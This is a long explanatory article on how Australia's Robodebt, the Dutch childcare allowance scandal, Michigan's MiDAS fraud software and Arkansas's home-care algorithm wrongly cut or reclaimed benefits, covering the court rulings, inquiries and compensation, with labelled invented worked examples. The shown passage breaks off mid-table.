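Section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed a form of averaging in specified circumstances. The officials who first proposed Robodebt cited it as their authority. The Royal Commission found that these officials, who were not lawyers, had completely misunderstood the section, but it had no evidence that they knew at the time that the scheme would be unlawful.

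In late 2014, in-house counsel at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015, a senior Human Services official, Mark Withnell, removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft briefing for ministers, along with the reference to needing new legislation. The version that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed in February did mention that the law would have to change, but the submission that went to Cabinet in March omitted both this and averaging, and stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

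A new law would have been hard to pass because, as the Royal Commission pointed out, parliament would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years before.

The government had several later chances to stop averaging income. In early 2017, after many newspaper reports of wrong debts, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that the government could use averaging "as a last resort", without citing any statute or case. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the department a draft opinion that averaging tax data to determine entitlement was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised. By then, members of the tribunal that hears social security appeals had also set aside debts calculated by averaging.

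Two recipients' Federal Court cases forced the government to reconsider averaging in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule, but also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady pay over the same period. The government then settled the second case, Amato's, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before that settlement became final, the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on tax data.

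In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia set out a test for invalid debt decisions when it approved the settlement of a class action. A decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government relied only on averaged tax data, without other evidence such as evidence of steady pay, to assume that the person had earned more than they reported. An averaged debt could therefore be invalid even if it happened to be correct, because the government had no grounds for believing that it was.

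### The defence that it was established practice

Ministers and officials often replied that the department had always used averaging. Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice and a "foundational way" of working. The Commission rejected that evidence as untrue, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

The general claim was partly true, because averaging did predate Robodebt. But officials had rarely used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other information that made the result credible. If a woman confirms that she earned the same wage throughout a job, dividing her total pay by the number of fortnights gives her correct fortnightly income, and the Commission accepted that this was legitimate. Robodebt averaged income without that confirmation. In any case, a statute still applies even if a department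 has disregarded it for years.

Officials also insisted that they averaged income only as a last resort, when people had not supplied anything better. But 60% of people in the pilots didn't respond, so averaging was going to be the usual method. Not responding is also very poor evidence that someone earned a steady wage. The person may have moved house, or may have worked for a firm that has since closed and can no longer provide payslips. Joel Townsend, an administrative law specialist at Monash University, told LSJ, a law society's journal, that the system had shifted the onus of proof from Centrelink to recipients. Before 2015, a lack of evidence about what someone had earned in a given fortnight was the department's problem, but under Robodebt it led to a debt for the recipient.

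### Counting the people and the money

Published totals for Robodebt range from 381,000 people to more than 800,000 cases, mostly because they measure different things. The 866,857 planned reviews were instances of possible overpayment over three financial years, so the same person could appear more than once, and a discrepancy did not necessarily mean a debt. The court found that the government unlawfully claimed a debt from 433,000 people, of whom 381,000 paid some of it.

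The class action had 648,000 members, according to SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious' with the government's response*, so it must have included many people outside the court's 433,000. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Prime Minister Albanese referred to "more than 500,000 victims" without explaining the count. The court's figure is the safest to use because it is clear who is in it.

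The dollar amounts are easier to reconcile. Of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, people had paid about A$751 million, and the government cancelled the remaining A$1 billion or so before collecting it. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower amounts, A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The A$1.751 billion almost certainly includes the refunded debts, so adding the two figures would count those debts twice.

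The New Daily puts the cost to the government at A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two class-action settlements of A$112 million and A$548.5 million. If that is where the figure comes from, nearly three-quarters of it is money the government had no lawful basis for claiming. The settlements are a real expense, and so is the cost of running the scheme, which is unknown. In 2015, the government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

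No one knows how much of the A$1.763 billion recipients really owed. The Royal Commission doubted that many of the genuine overpayments were large enough to justify pursuing people years later, and noted that some may have been smaller than the cost of recovering them.

### Compensation and the corruption findings

Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice received demands to repay a debt of more than A$14,000 (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026). The 2021 settlement of A$112 million was in addition to the refunds and covered interest and legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, 2021). Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved it, remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation, and found little evidence that ministers and senior officials had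 known the scheme was unlawful.

Evidence from the Royal Commission made that view harder to hold. Members of the class action appealed against the settlement in 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new agreement (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). He also allowed the applicants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. He wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

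The agreement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a class member died. About 125,000 people registered, and they will receive roughly A$3,500 each on average after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. They can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (2026). The rest of the A$548.5 million is for legal costs and running the compensation scheme.

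The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reported that the agency declined to investigate in June 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. But the agency opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026.

It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during his 2017 inquiry into the scheme. His report said the scheme complied with the law, and ministers cited that report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

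The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* (2026). The Royal Commission had judged him more harshly, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question, though this is a lesser charge than corruption. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts cannot admit key statements from its investigation and the remaining evidence was insufficient to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

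## Small discrepancies with total penalties

Robodebt added a 10% penalty to its debts, but the Dutch tax administration and Michigan's unemployment agency demanded much more. A Dutch family that left €300 of a childcare bill unpaid could have to repay a whole year's allowance, and a worker in Michigan could owe five times the amount of an overpayment that never happened.

### A year's allowance for an unpaid share

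The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of parents' childcare costs, with a larger part covered for families with lower incomes. Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution. The state pays the allowance in advance, so that parents can pay the nursery or childminder, and settles the final amount later.

Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost. Under the all-or-nothing rule, any shortfall meant they lost the allowance for the whole year, although they had already spent it on childcare. The Dutch House of Representatives found in its 2020 inquiry that a missing signature on the contract, or an error on one week's timesheet, could have the same result.

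Nadia, a hypothetical parent, has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The allowance covers 90%, so she receives €10,800 and must pay the remaining €1,200 herself, but she pays only €900.

| Nadia's year (invented) | All-or-nothing rule | Proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €0 | €11,700 |
| Allowance due | €0 | €10,530 |
| Allowance to repay | €10,800 | €270 |

If the state covers a fraction r of the cost C, and the parent leaves an amount u unpaid, the state reclaims rC under the all-or-nothing rule and ru under the proportionate rule. The first amount is C/u times the second, or 40 times in Nadia's case. The ratio doesn't depend on income, but the debt does. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a better-off family with the same bill, the same €300 unpaid and a third of the cost covered by the state would have to repay €4,000. Nadia has to repay €10,800 out of a smaller income.

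The rule also made nearly every parent a borderline claimant. Most people are well clear of an income limit, but this rule required perfect compliance, which left no margin for error. Suppose a file has to contain 40 items, such as monthly invoices, payments and timesheets, and each independently has a 99% chance of being in order. The chance that all of them are in order is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so a strict enough inspection would find a defect in about a third of the files even if every parent were honest.

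### How the Council of State upheld the rule

No statute explicitly stated the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009, the tax administration asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance to zero when a parent had not paid their own contribution. He replied that it could award a lower amount and should judge each case on its merits, but that the strict reading was "arguable". The administration believed it was dealing with fraud, so it chose the strict reading and then defended it in court.

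Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, nearly softened the rule in 2012. In a case about a childminding agency called De Appelbloesem, officials warned him that the repayments were about as large as a normal annual salary. On 17 December, he agreed to recover only the parents' own contributions. Two days later, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld a decision to set a parent's allowance to zero. Officials then advised Weekers that the law required full recovery, and he approved it. In the same ruling, the Council had said that a parent would remain entitled if the childminder had agreed to return the contribution as a gift. Two families could therefore end the year with the same amount of money, but only the one without a gift agreement would lose its allowance.

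The Council relied partly on Section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, which requires a person to repay the whole of any amount the administration reclaims. Dutch law also forbids decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose, but the Council held that the benefits legislation left no room to apply that principle. In June 2016, it ruled explicitly that the administration could not take account of the part of the costs that a parent could prove they had paid. This reasoning has a gap, because Section 26 requires people to repay everything they owe but does not determine how much they owe. That amount depends on how much allowance they were entitled to under the childcare law.

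The Council had accepted an exception for rounding differences, and in April 2019 it considered whether to allow a larger one. A parent had paid €11,775.56 of a €11,891 bill, and the administration had set the year's allowance to zero over the remaining €115.44, less than 1% of the cost. The Council ruled that the administration could not claim the parent had failed to pay, because the difference was so small and the parent had made regular monthly payments.

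On 23 October 2019, the Council abandoned the rule. It now held that the childcare law, which ties the allowance to the cost of care, allowed an award for the part of the cost that a parent had paid. It also required the administration to weigh the consequences for the family. Proportionate awards became part of the regulations that December. Parliament had not amended the relevant law in the meantime. Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, told the inquiry that the Council had presented its reversal as a response to developments in society, when it should have admitted that it had misread the childcare law. He had more sympathy for its strict reading of Section 26.

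### Stopping payments to whole groups

In 2013, a Bulgarian gang was found to have claimed Dutch housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. In response, the tax administration set up a team, known as CAF, to find people who organised fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, the benefits office could stop the allowance of every parent who used it and then demand proof from each of them. Officials assumed that 80% of the people in such a group were "bad" and 20% "good", but the inquiry found no figures to support this. In February 2014, the administration also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit, from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

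The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014, the benefits office decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. Investigators did not inspect the agency's records until late May. After consulting prosecutors, they concluded there was no evidence of fraud. The parents still had to account for their claims, and one missing document could cost them several years' allowance. By 2019, officials knew of more than 8,000 parents in other CAF cases.

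Mass inspection and the all-or-nothing rule were much more destructive together than either would have been alone. A separate project at the social affairs ministry shows that officials could foresee this. It aimed to force bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents with faulty paperwork. Officials knew from the start that 80% of the agencies often had no timesheets, so they could expect errors almost everywhere. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister who approved the project, later said he had not realised that parents would bear the cost.

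### The label that blocked repayment plans

A parent who could not repay a debt at once could normally ask for a personal plan. The tax administration set the monthly payment based on what the family could afford. After two years it stopped demanding payments, though it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three. It refused this plan to parents labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, whatever their income, or risk losing their car or home. They could also be refused debt counselling.

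The size of the debt largely determined who was considered for the label. Until mid-2016, the administration examined debts of more than €1,500 a year for intent or gross negligence. It then raised the threshold to €10,000 for efficiency. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling, without any check, everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. It is unclear whether anyone carried this out. There are signs that the administration could label people with debts below €1,500 for 2017.

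A proportionate debt of €270 would not have prompted an examination of Nadia's case under either threshold. The all-or-nothing rule makes her debt €10,800, which exceeds both. If an official then decides that she should have known she had to pay her share, she owes €450 a month for two years. The size of her debt is not evidence of whether she meant to deceive anyone, because it mostly reflects how much childcare she used and how little she earned.

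The administration applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a random sample, the finance ministry judged 94% of the labels unjustified under the 2020 criteria. A label also counted as unjustified if officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not told the parent those reasons, so the figure does not show how many of the parents were honest.

### Two parliamentary inquiries

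The 2020 inquiry committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath and concluded that the cabinet, parliament, the tax administration and the administrative courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. Responsibility had also been divided between two ministries. In late 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, and Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported them. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the policy, did not want to change the law, and neither minister pursued the proposal. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee's report.

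A second committee investigated how this could have happened, looking at social security and benefits more widely. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) describes legislation that had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. People were responsible for the accuracy of complicated information, errors were likely, and repayments and fines were high. The committee warned that the underlying patterns persisted. It recommended abolishing the benefits system, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, and moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary.

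It also blamed parliament, which had passed flawed laws and pressed for a hard line on fraud. People wrote and defended the rule that ruined the families, although a risk model had selected some of them.

### The €30,000 cliff

In December 2020, the government decided to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000. According to *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, a guide from Toeslagen, the benefits office, a parent qualifies if the administration wrongly stopped or reclaimed at least €1,500 of childcare allowance, or refused a personal payment plan for a debt of at least that size. Parents who lost less than €30,000 keep the full sum, and those with larger losses can have their case reassessed and receive more.

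The scheme has its own cliff, because a parent who wrongly had to repay €1,510 receives €30,000, while one who repaid €1,490 does not qualify for the payment. The government had reason to accept this, since a flat sum gets money to people in debt without repeating the long inspections of paperwork that had harmed them. But a flat sum also makes each decision about who counts as a victim worth at least €30,000, and the government made many of those decisions on weak evidence.

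In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported, from seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised these parents as victims because they said the tax administration had stopped their allowance without first writing to them, which would have denied them a chance to respond. Officials had warned from the start that records of the letters existed. According to NRC's sources, the responsible ministers also knew this but barred claim assessors from using the records, for fear of seeming to treat parents unfairly again. Government auditors have since confirmed that the records are accurate.

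If NRC's figure is right, the flat payments alone cost at least €600 million more than they should have. The extra cases also delayed help for actual victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

The finance ministry told NRC that it had prioritised parents' accounts because people widely assumed the letter records were incomplete. It also said that nobody could tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. On 3 July, the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026) accepted that the reporting had rightly raised questions in parliament. A week later, Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of the compensation, answered that she did not recognise the picture of 20,000 wrongly compensated parents.

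The ministry has a point about the files. A letter in the records shows that one ground for compensation was mistaken, but the same parent may have lost a year's allowance over a missing receipt, which the scheme also counts as wrongful. That is a reason to check the files, but the government has no plan to work out how much it wrongly paid. It decided in March 2025 not to ask for the money back, according to Palmen's (2025) answers to parliamentary questions.

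After what had happened, believing parents when evidence was missing was defensible, even if it meant more wrongful awards. But the government had usable records, and checking them would have reduced wrongful awards without refusing more real victims.

On 10 September 2026, Ceulemans's *Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie* (2026) asked the government to stop all compensation payments until it had checked the letter records in each case. Many victims are still waiting for a decision on further damages, such as harm to their health. The government had aimed to offer all of them a settlement by the end of 2027, but said in a letter of 12 October, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), that this target was at risk. Two days later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)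 reported that the government was likely to miss it, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

In the Netherlands, the paperwork usually had some real defect, however small, but Michigan's software, MiDAS, could create the discrepancy itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed unemployment benefit by the week. MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, including weeks after a person had lost the job.

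Suppose Marcus, an invented claimant, earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter. He then loses his job and receives a benefit of $300 a week for the remaining eight weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. If the system averages his $6,500 over all 13 weeks, he appears to have earned $500 a week, which is too much to qualify for any benefit. He therefore appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks and to have been overpaid $2,400.

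An overpayment is legally fraud only if the person meant to deceive the agency. MiDAS tested for intent with a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to the claimants in the federal case *Cahoo*, it asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the answers they could choose for the second question was that they had needed the money. The software found fraud when a person gave certain answers. It also found fraud when a person didn't reply within ten days, even if they had never seen the questionnaire.

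The agency could then reclaim the $2,400 benefit and add a penalty of up to four times that amount. With the maximum penalty of $9,600, Marcus would owe $12,000 before interest. Federal law requires states to penalize unemployment fraud, but the minimum penalty is 15%, which would have been $360.

An employee could have stopped the process by asking Marcus's employer for his last day of work, but no step required an employee to ask.

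### What the 93% figure measures

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS made without any employee taking part. The agency reversed 20,965 of them. The rate covers only these automatic accusations. It doesn't measure how many guilty people the software missed or how many benefit claims it got wrong overall, since most claimants were never accused. A reversed finding also doesn't mean the person was paid correctly, because someone who misread a form and received $200 too much was overpaid but did not commit fraud.

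In a later batch, the agency reversed about 47.5% of the findings. The 93% figure applies only to findings that no employee had touched, so quoting it alone makes the whole programme look worse than the evidence shows. But wrongly accusing people nearly half the time is still hard to defend when the accusation carries a fourfold penalty.

Both rates also depend on the agency judging its own work. By then, pending lawsuits gave it reason to be lenient, but it also had reason not to admit more mistakes than it had to. The Dutch sample has the same limitation. Its 94% is close to Michigan's 93% only by coincidence, because the Dutch figure measures how many labels lacked proper grounds or reasons, while Michigan's measures how many fraud findings the agency withdrew.

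### The Michigan lawsuits and the replacement for MiDAS

In two audits published in 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found serious weaknesses in MiDAS and in the agency's services to claimants. By then, the agency had stopped making fraud findings without staff. In early 2017, it settled a federal case, *Zynda*, and agreed to review past findings.

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, sued in 2015 on behalf of himself and others. The first dispute in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was over a deadline. People who sue the state in Michigan have to give notice within six months, and the agency argued that this period had begun when it sent the fraud notices. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began only when the state took someone's property. People who first learned of an accusation when their refund disappeared therefore had six months from the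 seizure to give notice.

The second question was whether they could claim damages, since no statute provided for them when the state violated the right to due process under Michigan's constitution. In 2022, the court ruled 4–3 that they could. The $20 million settlement followed within months.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* sued individual officials and the companies that had built and supported the software. Officials in the United States are often immune from such claims unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss the due process claim against the agency's officials on grounds of immunity, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was well established and the use of new software did not change the legal question.

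In 2017, Michigan's legislature cut the penalty to the amount of the overpayment for a first offence and one and a half times that amount for later ones. The agency kept using MiDAS, with employees deciding whether there had been fraud. In 2022, it chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a successor, uFACTS, under a contract worth about $78 million. Before anyone writes the new code, the state has to decide whether an unanswered questionnaire counts as evidence of intent.

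### Savings targets and penalty money

Both agencies had a financial interest in finding wrongdoing. In 2013, the Dutch tax administration received €25 million a year for extra checks on benefits, on condition that it earned the money back by preventing incorrect awards. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits office, told the 2020 inquiry that the ministries funding the checks wanted to recover the money from applications that had not led to a payment. A wrongful denial would count towards that recovery as much as a correct one, unless someone later subtracted it.

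In December 2018, the benefits office postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks because it had moved the staff who should have handled them to inspection work to meet the target. As a result, it took longer to correct its own errors while it looked for more errors by parents. Weekers testified that the plan would have been harmless unless people treated it as a target, in which case it was a perverse incentive. The benefits office treated it as a target until 2019.

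Michigan's incentive came from the penalties. Recovered benefits went back to the fund that pays unemployment insurance, but penalties and interest went into a separate fund that could pay for the agency's administration. That fund's balance grew from roughly $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Of the $12,000 in Marcus's case, $2,400 would repay benefits and $9,600 would go to the penalty fund.

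The evidence that money drove decisions is weaker in Michigan. The fund's growth shows who gained from the findings, but not that anyone designed the questionnaire to raise money, and a fourfold penalty would bring in a lot even if every accusation were true. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule dates from 2009, before the target was set, so the target can't have caused it. But the target did give the benefits office a reason to keep applying the rule. The Australian government also promised that Robodebt would save money.

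An agency could still have a budget for checks without being rewarded for mistakes, but it would have to count recoveries only after the appeal period had ended, subtract every debt it later cancelled, and record wrongly refused benefits as losses. Michigan's accounts would then have shown the 20,965 findings it reversed as a cost.

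## Sorting people into levels of care

Arkansas used software to set the hours of care in ARChoices, its programme of paid help at home for elderly and disabled people. Beneficiaries had already qualified, so the software set only how much care each of them would get. Its formula cut the hours of about 47% of them. The state accused nobody of fraud and reclaimed no money.

### From answers to hours

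Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article in The Verge, that only about 60 of the nurses' 280-odd questions affected the hours. The software scored those answers and followed a flowchart to place the person in one of the 23 groups.

InterRAI, an international non-profit network of health researchers, designed the questionnaire and the groups. Its method, known as case mix, starts from the care people already use. *Design Principles for HCBS Case Mix* (James, Fries and colleagues, 2015), a primer on home and community-based services that grew out of work with Arkansas and four other states, explains the steps. Researchers sort people with similar characteristics into groups, calculate each group's average care use, and divide it by the average for everyone to get the group's index. In an invented programme where people use an average of 20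 hours of care a week, a group that averages 24 hours has an index of 1.2.

A state can use the index to divide hours between groups, but it still has to choose the total. James and colleagues warn that case mix predicts usual care, but cannot identify the ideal amount or make up for an inadequately funded programme. If a state has given people too little help for years, groups based on that usual care will also get too little.

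The groups also predict each person's care use only loosely. The original 1985 version, for nursing homes, explained 38% of the variation in how much care residents used, which specialists considered very good. The standard deviation within groups was therefore √(1 − 0.38), or about 0.79, times the overall one. With the same fit, if weekly hours in the invented programme have a standard deviation of 10 overall, they have one of about 7.9 within groups. Some of that variation is unrelated to need, since a person with a daughter next door may use less paid care than one who lives alone. But a fixed allotment for each group also removes the differences that do reflect need.

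The Arkansas Department of Human Services chose the hours for each group and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas. Nobody could check whether the hours reflected past use, a budget target or a guess. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that Idaho introduced in 2011 to set care budgets. A judge found that the state had built it from a small, unrepresentative set of records. Idaho also failed to update the tool for current costs, although it knew it needed to do so every year.

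### A 3 instead of a 4

Walter, an invented claimant, needs help with moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, using it, and eating. Under a simplified rule, people who score 4 (extensive assistance) or more on at least two of these activities get 37 hours of care a week, and people who score that high on only one get 28. Walter scores 5 for getting on and off the toilet and 2 for both using it and eating. His nurse hesitates between 3 and 4 for moving in bed. If she enters 3 instead of 4, he gets 9 fewer hours a week, or about 39 fewer a month.

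Lecher found losses of that size in Arkansas, where some people lost dozens of hours of care a month because they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items. Brant Fries, interRAI's president and a co-author of the case-mix primer, said that with these systems "there are always people at the margin who are going to ..."

Some people will fall near any cut-off, but a state can choose how much they stand to lose. Suppose hours instead rose evenly from 10 to 46 over the 24 points available on Walter's four activities. He would then lose 1.5 hours a week over the disputed point. Having many groups is not a fault in itself. If a state splits every group in two and halves the steps between them, about twice as many people land in the wrong group, but each gains or loses half as much.

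A flowchart's results can also be hard to predict from the answers. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who challenged the system, said that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by sending them down a different branch. Fries denied this. De Liban also found that an assessor had recorded a person as having no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

The largest losses had a simpler cause. When the state filled in the table of hours, it in effect decided to cut care for the people who had been getting the most. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. In 2016 the software gave her 32, although her condition had not changed. Brown and colleagues report that Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town alderman with cerebral palsy whose parents cared for him, had the same cut. Under the two older programmes that ARChoices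 replaced, nurses could award up to 48 or 56 hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the new system limited most people to fewer than 40, but allowed more for those who met special criteria, such as relying on a machine to breathe. Unless Dobbs met one of those criteria, she would have lost more than 16 hours a week even with a perfect assessment.

About 100 people went to Legal Aid over roughly a year. Most had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. People with small cuts were less likely to look for a lawyer, so these figures don't show the typical loss. The state estimated that an ARChoices recipient cost an average of $18,170 a year, compared with $50,100 for someone in a nursing home or other institution. A cut that pushed a person into a nursing home would probably have cost the public more than it saved.

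### Errors in the code

Legal Aid first sued in federal court in 2016, and one of its clients was an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. While Fries was testifying about the algorithm, De Liban asked him to work out Jacobs's group himself from her answers. Fries did so, and after a break a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had been using the wrong calculation. The state restored Jacobs's hours.

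The company that ran the software had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Lecher reports that Fries later said the omission hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, which is over 1,500 people in a programme of more than 8,000. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which changed the results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The Markup (2020) reported that the two errors together reduced hours for "hundreds of people", which is too low if Fries's figure is right.

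The company's president admitted that the cerebral palsy coding was a mistake. It wrongly denied people hours that the state's own rules entitled them to. People with diabetes lost hours because a contractor chose the version without diabetes, apparently without anyone at the department knowing that there was a choice. The president and Fries both defended that version, which New York also used. Fries considered the choice between the versions "very, very marginal", although in his report he rated the other one a slightly better match for Arkansas. If he is right, this was a different kind of problem from the coding mistake, because both versions were defensible.

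The department was unable to notice either problem. Craig Cloud, who ran the responsible division, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

Fries agreed that most people couldn't easily understand the algorithm, but didn't think this mattered. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher. The owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean, but Arkansas had no comparable check on its algorithm. The state told the court that it did not regularly keep statistics on how many people had lost hours. It could have asked someone who understood the method to work through a sample of assessments by hand, as Fries did for Jacobs.

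### A rule adopted without proper notice

Arkansas agencies have to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. Cloud filled in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement* for the package of rules that created ARChoices. He wrote that the state was merging two programmes to be more efficient and raising the hourly rate for personal care from $16.76 to $18. He forecast $25.1 million of extra spending in the first full year, mostly because of the higher rate, so the state was not presenting the package as a cut. He did not mention in the statement that an algorithm would set people's hours, and he wrote that the public had suggested no alternatives.

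Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the formula until the department had adopted the rule properly, because the notice had not referred to the specific nature and significance of the new method. His ruling therefore didn't settle whether the formula measured need well.

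Within days, the department tried to reinstate the formula through an emergency rule. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The federal Medicaid agency had ruled out the obvious stopgap, which was to return to the nurses' judgement. De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm for setting hours, and that until 2016 Arkansas nurses had used an electronic questionnaire and still decided the hours themselves. He had a point, since a state can standardise the questions without standardising the hours it awards. But federal money covered about 70% of the programme's cost, so Arkansas was unlikely to test the argument. By mid-June 2018 it had 870 unprocessed applications, and another 1,360 people were due for their annual assessment.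 Blocking a bad formula with no approved replacement protected people who already had care but left new applicants waiting.

The department eventually adopted a new rule, and the trial court lifted its ban. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

### What Arkansas uses now

The replacement moved the problem to a different cut-off. The old system had reduced people's hours, but the new one found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. That figure does not show how many of the decisions were wrong.

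Arkansas now uses a standard questionnaire, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, to decide whether people need enough help to qualify for ARChoices. In its June 2026 *Notice of Rule Making*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services proposed adding instructions for ARChoices to the assessment manual. It acknowledged that it already followed these procedures but had never included them in the manual. Eight years earlier, Griffen had faulted the department for changing its method without clearly telling the public.

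The state handles ordinary personal care, a separate Medicaid benefit, differently. In January 2026 a contractor, Optum, was assessing adults, assigning each to a tier and calculating their hours, according to slides by Acentra Health (2026), the company that authorises the care. The calculation uses the Arkansas Department of Human Services' Task and Hour Standards, which add up the time needed for each task. In principle, a changed answer about bathing should affect only the time for bathing.

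The department wants to stop using the standard questionnaire for this benefit, because federal rules do not require it there. It first planned the change for April 2026 (*Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, 2025) and then proposed 1 September. Optum would check a person's medical claims for a relevant diagnosis, and a registered nurse employed by the company providing the care would assess the person face to face using an approved form. That company profits from a generous assessment, although adults could still receive no more than 64 hours of care a month. The department expected the new rules to save about $2.2 million in the first year.

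### The same answers in five jurisdictions

A person must meet the state's level of care before the state decides how many hours of care to provide. Under federal law, the person must need care that an institution would otherwise provide, but each state defines that need. Upturn, an advocacy group that studies technology, used public records to obtain the level-of-care formulas of four states and Washington, DC. All five start from the same interRAI questionnaire.

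In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) ran one Missouri resident's answers through all five formulas. The resident had heart and lung disease, diabetes, incontinence, severe pain and constant balance problems, and had previously had a stroke. They needed limited help with personal hygiene and dressing their lower body, and needed someone to set things up before they bathed or walked. They had received care at home for years, until Missouri changed its formula.

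| Jurisdiction | How people qualify | Result for the Missouri resident |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Match one of four profiles | Qualifies |
| Mississippi | Score 50 points out of 408.5 | Qualifies with 87.5 |
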